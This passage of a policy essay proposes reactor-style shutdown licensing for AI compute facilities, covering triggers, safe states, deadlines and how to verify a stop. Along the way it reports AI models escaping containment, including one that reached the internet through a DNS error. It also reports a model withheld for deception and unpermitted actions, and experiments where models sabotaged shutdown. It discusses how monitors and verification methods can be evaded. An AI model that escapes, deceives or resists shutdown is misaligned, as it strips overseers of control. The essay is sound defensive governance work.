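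OpenAI's July and August posts describe its first two pauses, and *Path to Astra* gives the August 28 date. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the length of the September pause. Anthropic described its summer pause on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Anadolu had reported Anthropic's disclosure of the three breaches. InfoCom reports the six-week delay.

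On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed its own twelve days later.

OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after tests showed that it deceived and acted without permission more than the previous model did. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that this was a separate decision. OpenAI still hoped to train further models from the same base.

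Each of OpenAI's three pauses came after a model had gotten past a control, and the company resumed after strengthening its safeguards. Lost-safeguard triggers would have required the safeguards first for some of the work. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not monitor every training and inference run that used tools. A limiting condition requiring such monitoring would have required the unmonitored runs to stop until they were monitored.

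Outsiders had few ways to check any of this. Neither OpenAI post names an outside body that confirmed what had stopped. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four independent evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. With access to source code and monitoring systems, the evaluators could probably tell whether a run had stopped. But their task is to assess safeguards, and OpenAI apparently still decides when a pause ends.

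### Where would the numbers come from?

The main objection to all four kinds of trigger is that nobody can derive their numbers, because AI has no theory equivalent to the one used to set a reactor's limits. Those limits come from a safety analysis. An engineer who knows how much heat the fuel gives off can calculate how long the plant can go without cooling.

A drafter who wants to limit how long a workload may run unmonitored would need to start from how quickly an unwatched model could do harm. The model that posted to GitHub took an hour to find a way out, which suggests a limit of less than an hour. But that is one incident with one model, and earlier models had given up, while the next might need only five minutes.

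Stelling and colleagues found that none of the companies states the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity, and none adequately shows that its safeguards would keep the risk below a stated level.

One reply is that lost-safeguard triggers need less theory, because an operator can see that the monitor is off without predicting what a model will do. Most completion times for reactors came from judgment, so a drafter could reasonably choose 30 minutes and shorten it if experience showed the need.

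This reply works for time limits, but it doesn't show that the listed safeguards are enough. In September 2026, after OpenAI had been strengthening its isolation for two months, the model in training got out through an error in the settings for DNS, the internet's address book. An operator in that position would have reported its safeguards as working until the model reached the internet.

The other reply is that AI companies could write something like the missing analysis. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.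 It wrote that this documentation would ideally meet the standard of a safety case.

A safety case could supply limits in much the way a reactor's accident analysis does, because the argument rests on assumptions that the license can turn into conditions. The type of limit depends on the argument:

- If the developer argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the limit is the test score at which that is no longer credible.
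- If it argues that safeguards would contain the model, each safeguard in the argument becomes a limiting condition.
- If it argues that the model is unlikely to attempt harm, the limit might be a rate of misbehavior in tests.

The last of these is the weakest basis for a numerical trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist writes in an essay that when models meet situations unlike their training, "it can be hard for us to be sure how they will act". A low rate of misbehavior in familiar tests may therefore be poor evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

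The proposal is still mostly a plan. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as in nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The veto is a real check, but the managers all work for the company, whereas the NRC must approve a reactor's limits.

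Specialists are still arguing over the basics of safety cases for frontier AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate "nascent" and propose rethinking its foundations.

A drafter could therefore use a safety case to decide which safeguards to list well before it could justify precise numbers. Until then, the numbers would have to be cautious guesses. OpenAI did something similar with its long-running model. Its first safeguards were "deliberately conservative", and it later tuned them to reduce interruptions. Under a license, the regulator would have to approve any such loosening.

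### Reasons not to look

A duty that starts when the operator discovers an incident, or when a model does too well on a test, gives the operator a reason to look less hard. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge". An AI company would also save money by monitoring less, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored.

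Records can hurt a company in court as well. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If each such incident also stopped a facility, staff would be under pressure to classify the next one as harmless. OpenAI's guidelines could add to this pressure because they would make incident response part of senior managers' performance reviews. If the reviews punish managers for having incidents, rather than for handling them badly, they will want fewer incidents on record.

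The best remedy is to make missed tests and lost monitoring data triggers too, so that the workload has to stop just as it would after a bad result. OpenAI's guidelines already include a similar rule, that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. An operator would then gain nothing by ignoring its alarms. A license could also require outside evaluators to run the capability tests, though they would still depend on the operator for access to the model.

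A license can also encourage honest reporting by limiting the downtime that follows a report. If the operator has to stop only the affected workload, and can restart it as soon as it has repaired the safeguard, the downtime lasts hours instead of weeks.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for AI developers, would keep a company that pauses from falling behind its competitors. When one company's model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, the others are notified and pause related work too. But every company would then want its rivals to pass, and would sympathize with a rival that tests gently because it expects to fail. A fixed schedule of tests would still be necessary, and any company that missed a test would have to stop.

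## What an AI compute facility would have to stop, and how fast

The company that can cut off the workloads should hold the license. But at an AI compute facility, the building's operator, the cloud company that runs and rents out the chips, and the model's developer may each be able to cut off some of the workloads.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how cloud companies could act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. It compares them to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and turn some away. A cloud company would keep records of who uses its chips, check what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules.

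| Company | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Building operator | How much power each hall draws | Power to a hall or to the whole site |
| Cloud company | Customers' bills and basic data on how they use the chips | A customer's account, chips and network connections |
| Model developer | The model's actions, its test results and the state of its safeguards | A training run, the model's answers and any tools the developer provides |

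Heim and colleagues think a cloud company could probably tell from billing and hardware data whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the customer has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the company could not tell whether the customer had run a required test. It could therefore enforce a limit on total computing by itself, but it would often not know that a developer's monitoring had failed.

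The developer knows the most but also has the most to lose by stopping. The best licensee is probably the cloud company, as long as the license requires the developer to keep it informed. For example, the developer could send a continuous signal that its safeguards are working, and the cloud company would have to stop the workload if the signal ended. Perez quotes a similar rule from an 1898 railway rule book, under which a driver who had run over a warning detonator had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

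Some developers run their own data centers, so one company would be both developer and operator. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not escape the rules by classifying the work as internal.

No law yet gives cloud companies this shutdown duty. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. He found no rule in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power. California's SB 1047 would have required some operators of computing clusters to maintain a shutdown capability, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

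### Four safe states

Reactor licenses define a safe state by mode, such as hot or cold shutdown. A license for an AI compute facility could use four states, listed roughly from narrowest to broadest. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model.

| Safe state | What it removes | What hazard remains |
|---|---|---|
| The affected models have no outside network access, apart from a monitored channel for users' requests | The models' own access to outside systems | The models can still misuse systems inside the facility, and users' software can still act on their answers |
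| Training halted, with a checkpoint saved | Further gains in ability from that run | Anyone who holds the checkpoint can resume the run, and finished models still serve users |
| Service to users halted | New answers from the facility's copies of the model | Instructions already sent, the stored model, and copies at other sites |
| Chips powered down | All computing on those chips | Copies at other sites, and changes the model has already made to outside systems |

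An AI agent consists of a model and a program that acts on the model's output, and Perez points out that the two often run on different companies' servers. If a customer runs the program, blocking the model's own connections does little to stop the agent. The operator has to stop answering the customer's requests, and even then the program keeps running with the instructions it already has.

None of the four states requires the operator to delete the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) argues that outsiders may be unable to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so a hidden copy does not need a large data center. Deletion would also destroy evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights and operating records when the government orders a stop. The license could require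 the operator to store a checkpoint that may be dangerous on hardware with no network connection.

### Lessons from process plants

Perez gives chemical plants and refineries as examples of facilities that have to shut down in a set order. A plant holds hot, pressurized or reacting material, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the release the shutdown was meant to prevent. Trained staff therefore follow written procedures, and automatic systems bring the plant to a defined safe state.

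Chips hold no pressure, so cutting their power releases nothing. As at a hazardous plant, though, an abrupt stop can leave work in a harmful state. An AI agent may leave a customer's database half converted, payments scheduled for the next morning, and instructions waiting on other companies' servers. In an orderly stop, the operator would refuse new tasks, cancel the scheduled ones and tell each customer what remains unfinished.

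The order of shutdown also matters because some safeguards need power. Perez recounts the disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. An engineer had parked an oil train on a slope and set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurized. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. At an AI compute facility, cutting the power to a hall could similarly switch off the monitors or the equipment that blocks outside connections while some models were still running, so the operator should switch those systems off last. A sudden power cut can also corrupt the logs that investigators need.

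The comparison is weaker in two respects. Several companies may have to act to stop one AI agent, whereas a plant usually has one operator. An AI model may also interfere with its own shutdown, which chemicals can't do. Perez cites experiments in which some models, in up to 97 percent of runs, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Those tests were artificial and don't show how common the behavior is in practice, but they are a good reason to put the stop controls where the model can't change them. Plants have had to guard their controls too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers.

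### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how a stop works in practice, although it followed a government order. Both products used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners.

The cause, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the technique involved only routine defensive work. The government disclosed no specific finding of its own, so the public account of the danger comes mostly from Anthropic, which wanted the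 model back in service.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government telephones and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written directive arrives, barring all foreign nationals |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page reports the suspension |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
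| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the call and the 10 p.m. time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports the arrival of the directive. The time of the status notice comes from a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

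The stop therefore took about three and a half to four and a half hours from the written directive, and up to nine hours from the first demand. Anthropic officials spent some of that time disputing the danger with the administration. A self-executing duty would remove that dispute, but there is no public record of how long the technical work took.

Anthropic could not complete the stop alone. It asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Early the next morning, the web-hosting company Netlify reported that its customers' requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

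Of the four safe states, this was a halt to service, limited to two products. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and it did not mention halting training or powering down chips in either of its posts. The halt also affected users the order did not cover. A license should require the operator to be able to stop a single model, customer or type of use, and to test that ability regularly.

Before the restart, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards. Access returned on Anthropic's own services before it returned through the cloud companies. It was sensible to repair, test and restore access in stages, but a license could also state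 in advance what repair would be enough, which no published rule had done for Anthropic.

### Deadlines for training

The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. That gives:

operations in six hours = 4 × 10¹⁹ × 21,600 ≈ 8.6 × 10²³

If the license required the operator to halt a run at 10²⁶ operations and allowed six hours, the run would overshoot by less than 1 percent, which is probably tolerable if the model is isolated and its monitors are working. A reactor's 72-hour repair time would be far too long, because the same chips could complete an entire run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act, in about 69 hours.

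A fixed number of hours also favors large facilities. With a million chips, six hours would add almost 9 percent to the run. The license could instead limit the number of operations. An allowance of 10²⁴ operations, or 1 percent of the total, would last about seven hours at the smaller facility and 42 minutes at the larger one.

Any such number will become outdated. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the high end of that range, a run that takes 29 days now would take about 12 hours on the same chips a year later, and about half of it could be completed before a six-hour deadline. The license should therefore set a date for reviewing the allowance.

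The equipment hardly needs six hours to shut down. A reactor crew has to cool hot metal slowly, but a training run can stop almost at once and lose only the work done since its last checkpoint, which is at most an hour's computing if the developer saves one every hour. A longer deadline would mainly give staff time to check that the trigger is real.

### Deadlines for a model acting on outside systems

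When a model is already acting on outside systems, the number of operations is a poor measure of the harm. Making a single payment or stealing a file may take very little computing and be impossible to reverse.

The model can also do a lot of work in six hours. If each copy needed eight chips, the facility could run 12,500 copies at once. Even at human speed, they would together do 75,000 hours of work, or about 37 years of full-time work for one person. The model may work much faster than that. In an early test that Anthropic publicized, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

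The operator should have only minutes to shut down, and an automatic trip should act before the operator does. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected most violations three or four steps before they happened. A person could easily miss such a short warning, but equipment could cut the connection.

The deadlines below are illustrative. As in the general shutdown rule for reactors, they all run from discovery of the trigger.

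| Trigger | Cut outside network access | Halt the workload | Power down the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run reaches its computing total before the developer has done the required tests | Already cut | 6 hours, with a checkpoint | Not required |
| Nobody has monitored a model with outside access for 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | Only if the operator cannot halt the workload |
| A model is acting in an outside system without permission | Automatically, or by hand within 5 minutes if the trip fails | 15 minutes, for every copy of that model at the facility | 1 hour, if the operator cannot confirm that the model has stopped |

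In the last case, halting the workload includes halting service to users, because their software may be carrying out the harmful instructions. Powering down is the last resort, since it also stops other customers' work and can destroy evidence.

### What a stop costs users

Axios reports that when Fable 5 went offline, developers found automated work stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models. Many could fall back on Anthropic's other models. A hospital that relied on a single model for scheduling and had no substitute would have been much worse off.

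The costs of a stop can also continue after it ends. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. That concern is reasonable, but weighing it when a shutdown is due would give the operator an argument for continuing to run. It would be better to settle the matter when the regulator issues the license. The license could require the operator to keep an approved fallback model ready and to agree on a plan with each customer that provides an essential service.

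The license could also allow a short period to finish or undo tasks already in progress. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let planes in the air continue to their next planned landing. The license might allow similar time for a model halfway through converting a hospital's records if a missed test triggered the shutdown, but it should not if the model itself was causing harm.

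### Work that moves to another site

If one facility stops, its work may move elsewhere. Customers can most easily switch to another company's model, as some did in June. Some of them chose cheaper Chinese models, which a US license would not cover.

Moving a finished model is almost as easy. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading openly available models take up around one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in about 13 minutes. The new site would need only a few chips to run the model. Once a copy has left, shutting down the original facility no longer contains the model.

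Moving a large training run is much harder, because the developer needs another big cluster. Barnett notes that a relatively small number of large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes such clusters easier to track. Tracking could become harder if developers learn to train across many small sites, or if smuggled chips accumulate in places that governments don't monitor. Heim and colleagues warn that many countries would need to adopt their scheme, because AI work could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight.

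The simplest way around a shutdown is to resume the stopped workload at another site. The license can forbid this until the operator has met the conditions for restarting. The rule has to bind the developer as well as the cloud company, because otherwise the developer could take its checkpoint to another cloud company without the first one breaching its license. Even then, the rule would not stop a thief or a foreign company that already had a copy. Halting the training run of a model that could do serious harm is therefore safer than relying on stopping the finished model later.

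## Verifying that an AI compute facility has stopped

Suppose the system that monitors a model with outside access fails at noon. Under the illustrative deadlines for an AI compute facility, the trigger occurs at 12:30, after 30 minutes without monitoring. If the operator notices at once, it must halt the workload by 1 p.m. A regulator who checks the case later has to determine whether the trigger occurred, whether the required workload stopped in time, and whether it stayed stopped until the operator had repaired the monitor.

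Each question needs different evidence. An electricity meter may show that the chips went idle at 12:50, but it can't show whether the monitor had failed. The third question also needs evidence from outside the building, because the workload may have resumed at another site.

Three reports cover most of the available methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent "layers" of checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon such methods could be ready. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and examines where enforcement would fail first. All three address treaties, in which one government checks another that may be trying hard to cheat.

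### Turning everything off

A full power-down is far easier to confirm than a halt of training while other work continues. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a simulation that gives a rough idea of the difference. Their settings for a single accelerator board, which carries one AI chip, imply these figures:

| State of the board | Power |
|---|---|
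| Powered down | None |
| On, with no workload | 250 watts |
| Answering users' requests | About 675 watts on average |
| Training | Between about 845 and 1,100 watts, rising and falling roughly once a second |

These numbers come from a model, not chip measurements. They are plausible, since Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 1,000 watts per chip.

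At these settings, a facility with 100,000 boards would draw about 100 megawatts while training and 25 megawatts with every chip idle. If the operator powered the boards down, the meter on their power supply would read zero, and an inspector could confirm that without knowing anything about AI. If the operator halted training and used the same chips to serve users, the reading would fall only to about 68 megawatts. A slower training run might give much the same reading on an ordinary meter.

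Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat powering down as the fallback. If monitoring left doubt, the operator would switch the chips off and inspectors would check continuously that they stayed off. As a last resort, the whole facility would close. They consider powering down reliable because an operator can cut power to every chip in a building from one point. Barnett adds that inspectors could confirm that chips were physically disconnected, but the operator would lose the income from serving users. A regulator that can verify only a power-down must either demand a much broader stop than the danger requires or accept weaker evidence.

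### Six methods

| Method | What it measures | What it can tell apart | Who must be trusted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity metering | Power or current at the building, the server rack or the chip | On from off and, in tests, training from other work | Whoever installs and seals the meter | Meters exist; using them to detect training is experimental |
| Network monitoring | Data moving between chips or out of the site | Isolated from connected; expected traffic from unexpected | Whoever builds and inspects the device | Taps between chips are a proposal |
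| Records kept by the chips | Activity counters, or signed records of code and data | Training from other work; one declared workload from another | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Counters exist; complete signed records are a proposal |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work gives the claimed results | True from false declarations | Whoever runs the chips used for the check | A proposal |
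| Inspectors on site | Chips, cables, seals and the operator's logs | Powered from unpowered; present from missing | The inspectors | Usable now |
| Staff reports | What employees know | Potentially any breach | Employees, and whoever protects them | Usable now, with uncertain results |

### Electricity metering

When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls regularly. Serving users doesn't produce this pattern, because requests start and finish at different times.

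Kimpson and colleagues tested a program that follows the rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised large training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the recordings that had no large run. Both sets of recordings included eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, so the program had to distinguish a large run from smaller ones. A similar distinction might be needed under a license that required the operator to halt a large run but permitted smaller ones.

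The meter would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. Averaging over a full second would weaken the signal about a hundredfold.

No real facility with many chips has supplied data for this test. The program also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it, and it doesn't identify which model is training. If a regulator judged every five-minute recording separately, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day. A full day of readings is more reliable. Over a day, the program detected at least 87 percent of runs even with the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. But a day is much longer than the deadlines for stopping a workload, so a building's meter is better at showing that training has stayed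 stopped than that it stopped on time.

A probe on the chip's power cable gives a faster, more detailed signal. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used recordings of 17 models in training and in ordinary use. Kimpson and colleagues cite a probe that distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

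Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a check that needs no examples of forbidden work. The regulator first records the chip's supply current while it does the work the operator has declared. The monitor then raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles that recording. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of data from one Nvidia H200 chip. The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

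That would be fast enough for any deadline in the illustrative license, but the test covered only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in a large facility. If each chip produced one every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. The regulator would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, which would probably happen during a large training run.

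The check also depends on an honest and complete first recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would at least notice that something was wrong. Other faults in the recording made the monitor miss training without warning. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording and occasionally test the monitor with a known training run, much as a reactor operator tests its generators. Kimpson found that such a test exposes only some faulty recordings.

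### Network monitoring

The narrowest safe state requires the operator to cut a model's outside access, and a device on the site's external connections could show whether data was still leaving. Confirming that one workload inside the site has stopped is harder. Baker and colleagues propose taps that log a random sample of the data moving between racks, servers or individual chips. The regulator would compare the sample with the traffic it expects from the declared work.

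Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips for taps to capture everything the chips exchange. Taps placed farther away would be easier to install but would capture less. They would also be useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shared its keys, and sharing them could make the model easier to steal.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler approach of limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow link to everything outside. The slow link would carry text to users but not the much larger volume of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. They think this would need physical access to the chips and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the operator's code.

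This looks like the most practical way to confirm that large-scale training has halted while service continues, because an inspector only has to check that the limit is in place. A single group could still train a small model, but at the earlier example's speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 128 chips would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold. To apply the limit within hours of a trigger, the operator would have to build it into its network in advance.

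### Records kept by the chips

AI chips already have counters that report power use, temperature and similar measurements to the operator's software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these counters to distinguish training from other work without slowing the chips. It reports that another method identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time. Kimpson cites a study of ordinary counters on nine types of chip that achieved 98 percent accuracy, but detection fell to 43 percent for one kind of disguised work. The operator also controls the hardware that produces the readings, so a regulator would want to compare them with its own meter.

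Unlike an electricity meter, a signed record would show the regulator which model was running at 1 p.m. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software would record which code and data produced each result and add a digital signature that the operator couldn't forge. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of this system exists as open-source software, but a complete record would also have to prove that the operator hadn't left anything out.

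Such a record is only as trustworthy as the chip's security. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but others are permanent. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Under this method, the operator declares what its chips did and stores enough data for someone to repeat it. The regulator picks random segments, runs them again on chips it trusts, and checks that the results roughly match. It then compares the total declared work with the total time the chips were active, a comparison known as compute accounting. Baker and colleagues give one version of the sum:

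chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed efficiency)

The check doesn't have to account for every chip-hour, as long as the unexplained remainder is too small to be dangerous. A facility with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the operator can account for 95 percent of them, the remaining 5 percent could perform about 1.7 × 10²³ operations a day at the speed in the earlier example. An undeclared run would then need about 58 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and about 580 days to reach 10²⁶.

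Efficiency is the uncertain term, because chips may achieve anything from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of their theoretical speed, depending on the work. If the regulator assumes 50 percent and an honest operator achieves 40, a fifth of the operator's chip-hours will appear unaccounted for. Assuming a lower efficiency would avoid this error but make undeclared work easier to hide.

Re-running takes place after the event, so it can't confirm a stop within minutes, but it could help establish whether the trigger occurred. A system that monitors a model's actions may itself be an AI model, and a regulator could run it again on stored actions to check whether it produces the same verdicts as the operator's log. If the log had no verdicts between noon and 12:30, or if the verdicts didn't match, the regulator would have evidence that monitoring had failed.

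The method still needs research. Large training runs don't repeat exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences, which a regulator has to distinguish from false results. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible for inference.

### Inspectors and staff

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspections could begin immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leaves. Inspectors can confirm that chips have no power, a cable is disconnected and a seal is unbroken. But they can't tell what a running server is computing by looking at it. To find out, they need the log from the operator's job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, and an independent measurement to compare it with.

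Employees may be the only people who know that a monitor was off or that a manager classified an alarm as harmless. Many employees work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest paying rewards for confirmed reports and having relevant employees regularly visit the inspectors' office in private, so that a visit doesn't identify an informant.

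It is unclear how well this would work. A small, loyal team might keep a breach to itself, and companies may need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering. The lack of complaints at Upper Big Branch is another reason not to treat silence as evidence of compliance.

### With a right of entry

A treaty inspector may distrust the other country's chips, meters and officials, and has to assume that its government is helping to hide any breach. Many of the technical methods are meant to make up for access that the inspector is unlikely to get. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, and that many of their methods would also suit domestic regulation.

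A national regulator with a legal right of entry could arrive unannounced, attach its own meter, copy the scheduler's log and question the engineers who were on shift. The license could make refusal itself a breach. Staff who falsified records would risk prosecution, as they do at reactors, and the law could protect those who report a breach. Chip records would also be more credible, because most operators buy their chips from a manufacturer with little reason to help them cheat. A company that designs its own chips would be an exception.

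In the noon example, the regulator could compare the monitor's log, the scheduler's log, the power readings and the network traffic. Any of these might be wrong, but a false account would have to match all four. This check falls well short of what a treaty between rivals might require, but it is probably enough for a licensed company that wants to keep its license.

The right of entry would have to cover everyone who holds part of the evidence. The building's operator has the main electricity meter, the cloud company has the scheduler, and the developer has the monitoring log. If the statute covered only the licensee, the regulator might be able to confirm that a customer's chips had stopped but not why. The right also ends at the border, so the regulator couldn't use it to check whether the workload had resumed abroad.

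### Chips that need permission to run

A regulator could require chips that stop by themselves, instead of checking whether the operator stopped. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid permission, a small digital file with an expiry date and the signature of its authorized issuer. The chip checks both, and it stops or slows down if no new permission arrives before the old one expires. The method is called "offline" because the chip doesn't need a constant connection to the issuer.

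*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable version, in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles everything going in and out. This processor could require permission for all computations or only for some, such as those above a stated size. It could also block the chip if the owner missed a regular software update, for example one due every three months. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

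If AI chips needed permission to keep running, the workload would stop automatically unless someone renewed that permission. This would replace the operator's duty to shut down, so nobody at the company would have to admit that a triggering event had occurred. It would also help show that the workload had stayed stopped, since chips moved to another site would still need permission.

A facility could keep running until its current permission expired, so a three-month permission could delay a stop by almost three months after the issuer decided not to renew. Enforcing a 30-minute deadline this way would require permissions that lasted less than 30 minutes, but then a fault of that length at the issuer could stop every facility it served. Permissions lasting several days might be a sensible compromise, as a backstop to the operator's duty to stop much sooner. The chip would also need to warn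 the operator before the permission expired, so that the operator could save its work and shut down in an orderly way.

The technology isn't ready for a license to depend on it. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but said several technical problems remained and early versions might be less secure. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", but concedes that not all mechanisms requiring new hardware are ready to deploy. One of its authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

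#### Power over every chip

Whoever issues the permissions could switch off all licensed computing. A government might withhold them from a company that had criticized it, or threaten to do so to win an unrelated dispute. Someone who stole the signing key could issue permissions to anyone.

A US agency could in effect suspend a license by letting a permission expire, without giving the licensee the usual notice and chance to comply. A statute should therefore require the issuer to renew permissions unless a listed trigger has occurred, and treat any other refusal as a suspension.

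Two technical safeguards could limit this power. One is to require several independent parties to approve a refusal. In the other, which Baker and colleagues outline, a small set of the operator's own chips would issue the permissions, and the regulator would monitor all communication with those chips but couldn't block any of it.

The second arrangement fits a self-executing duty better. Once a trigger occurred, the operator would still have to stop, by no longer issuing permissions, and the regulator would have a record if the operator continued. But a determined operator could keep its chips running, which the automatic version is meant to prevent.

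### What remains hard to verify

All these methods work best on facilities that the regulator knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the detection of undeclared clusters to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing, because small facilities are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. They cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organization, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but matched only 15 percent of the total to specific facilities. Epoch looked only for large sites, so governments could probably find more. A national regulator could also require sellers to report each buyer and installation site, but it would still have to find the chips already sold.

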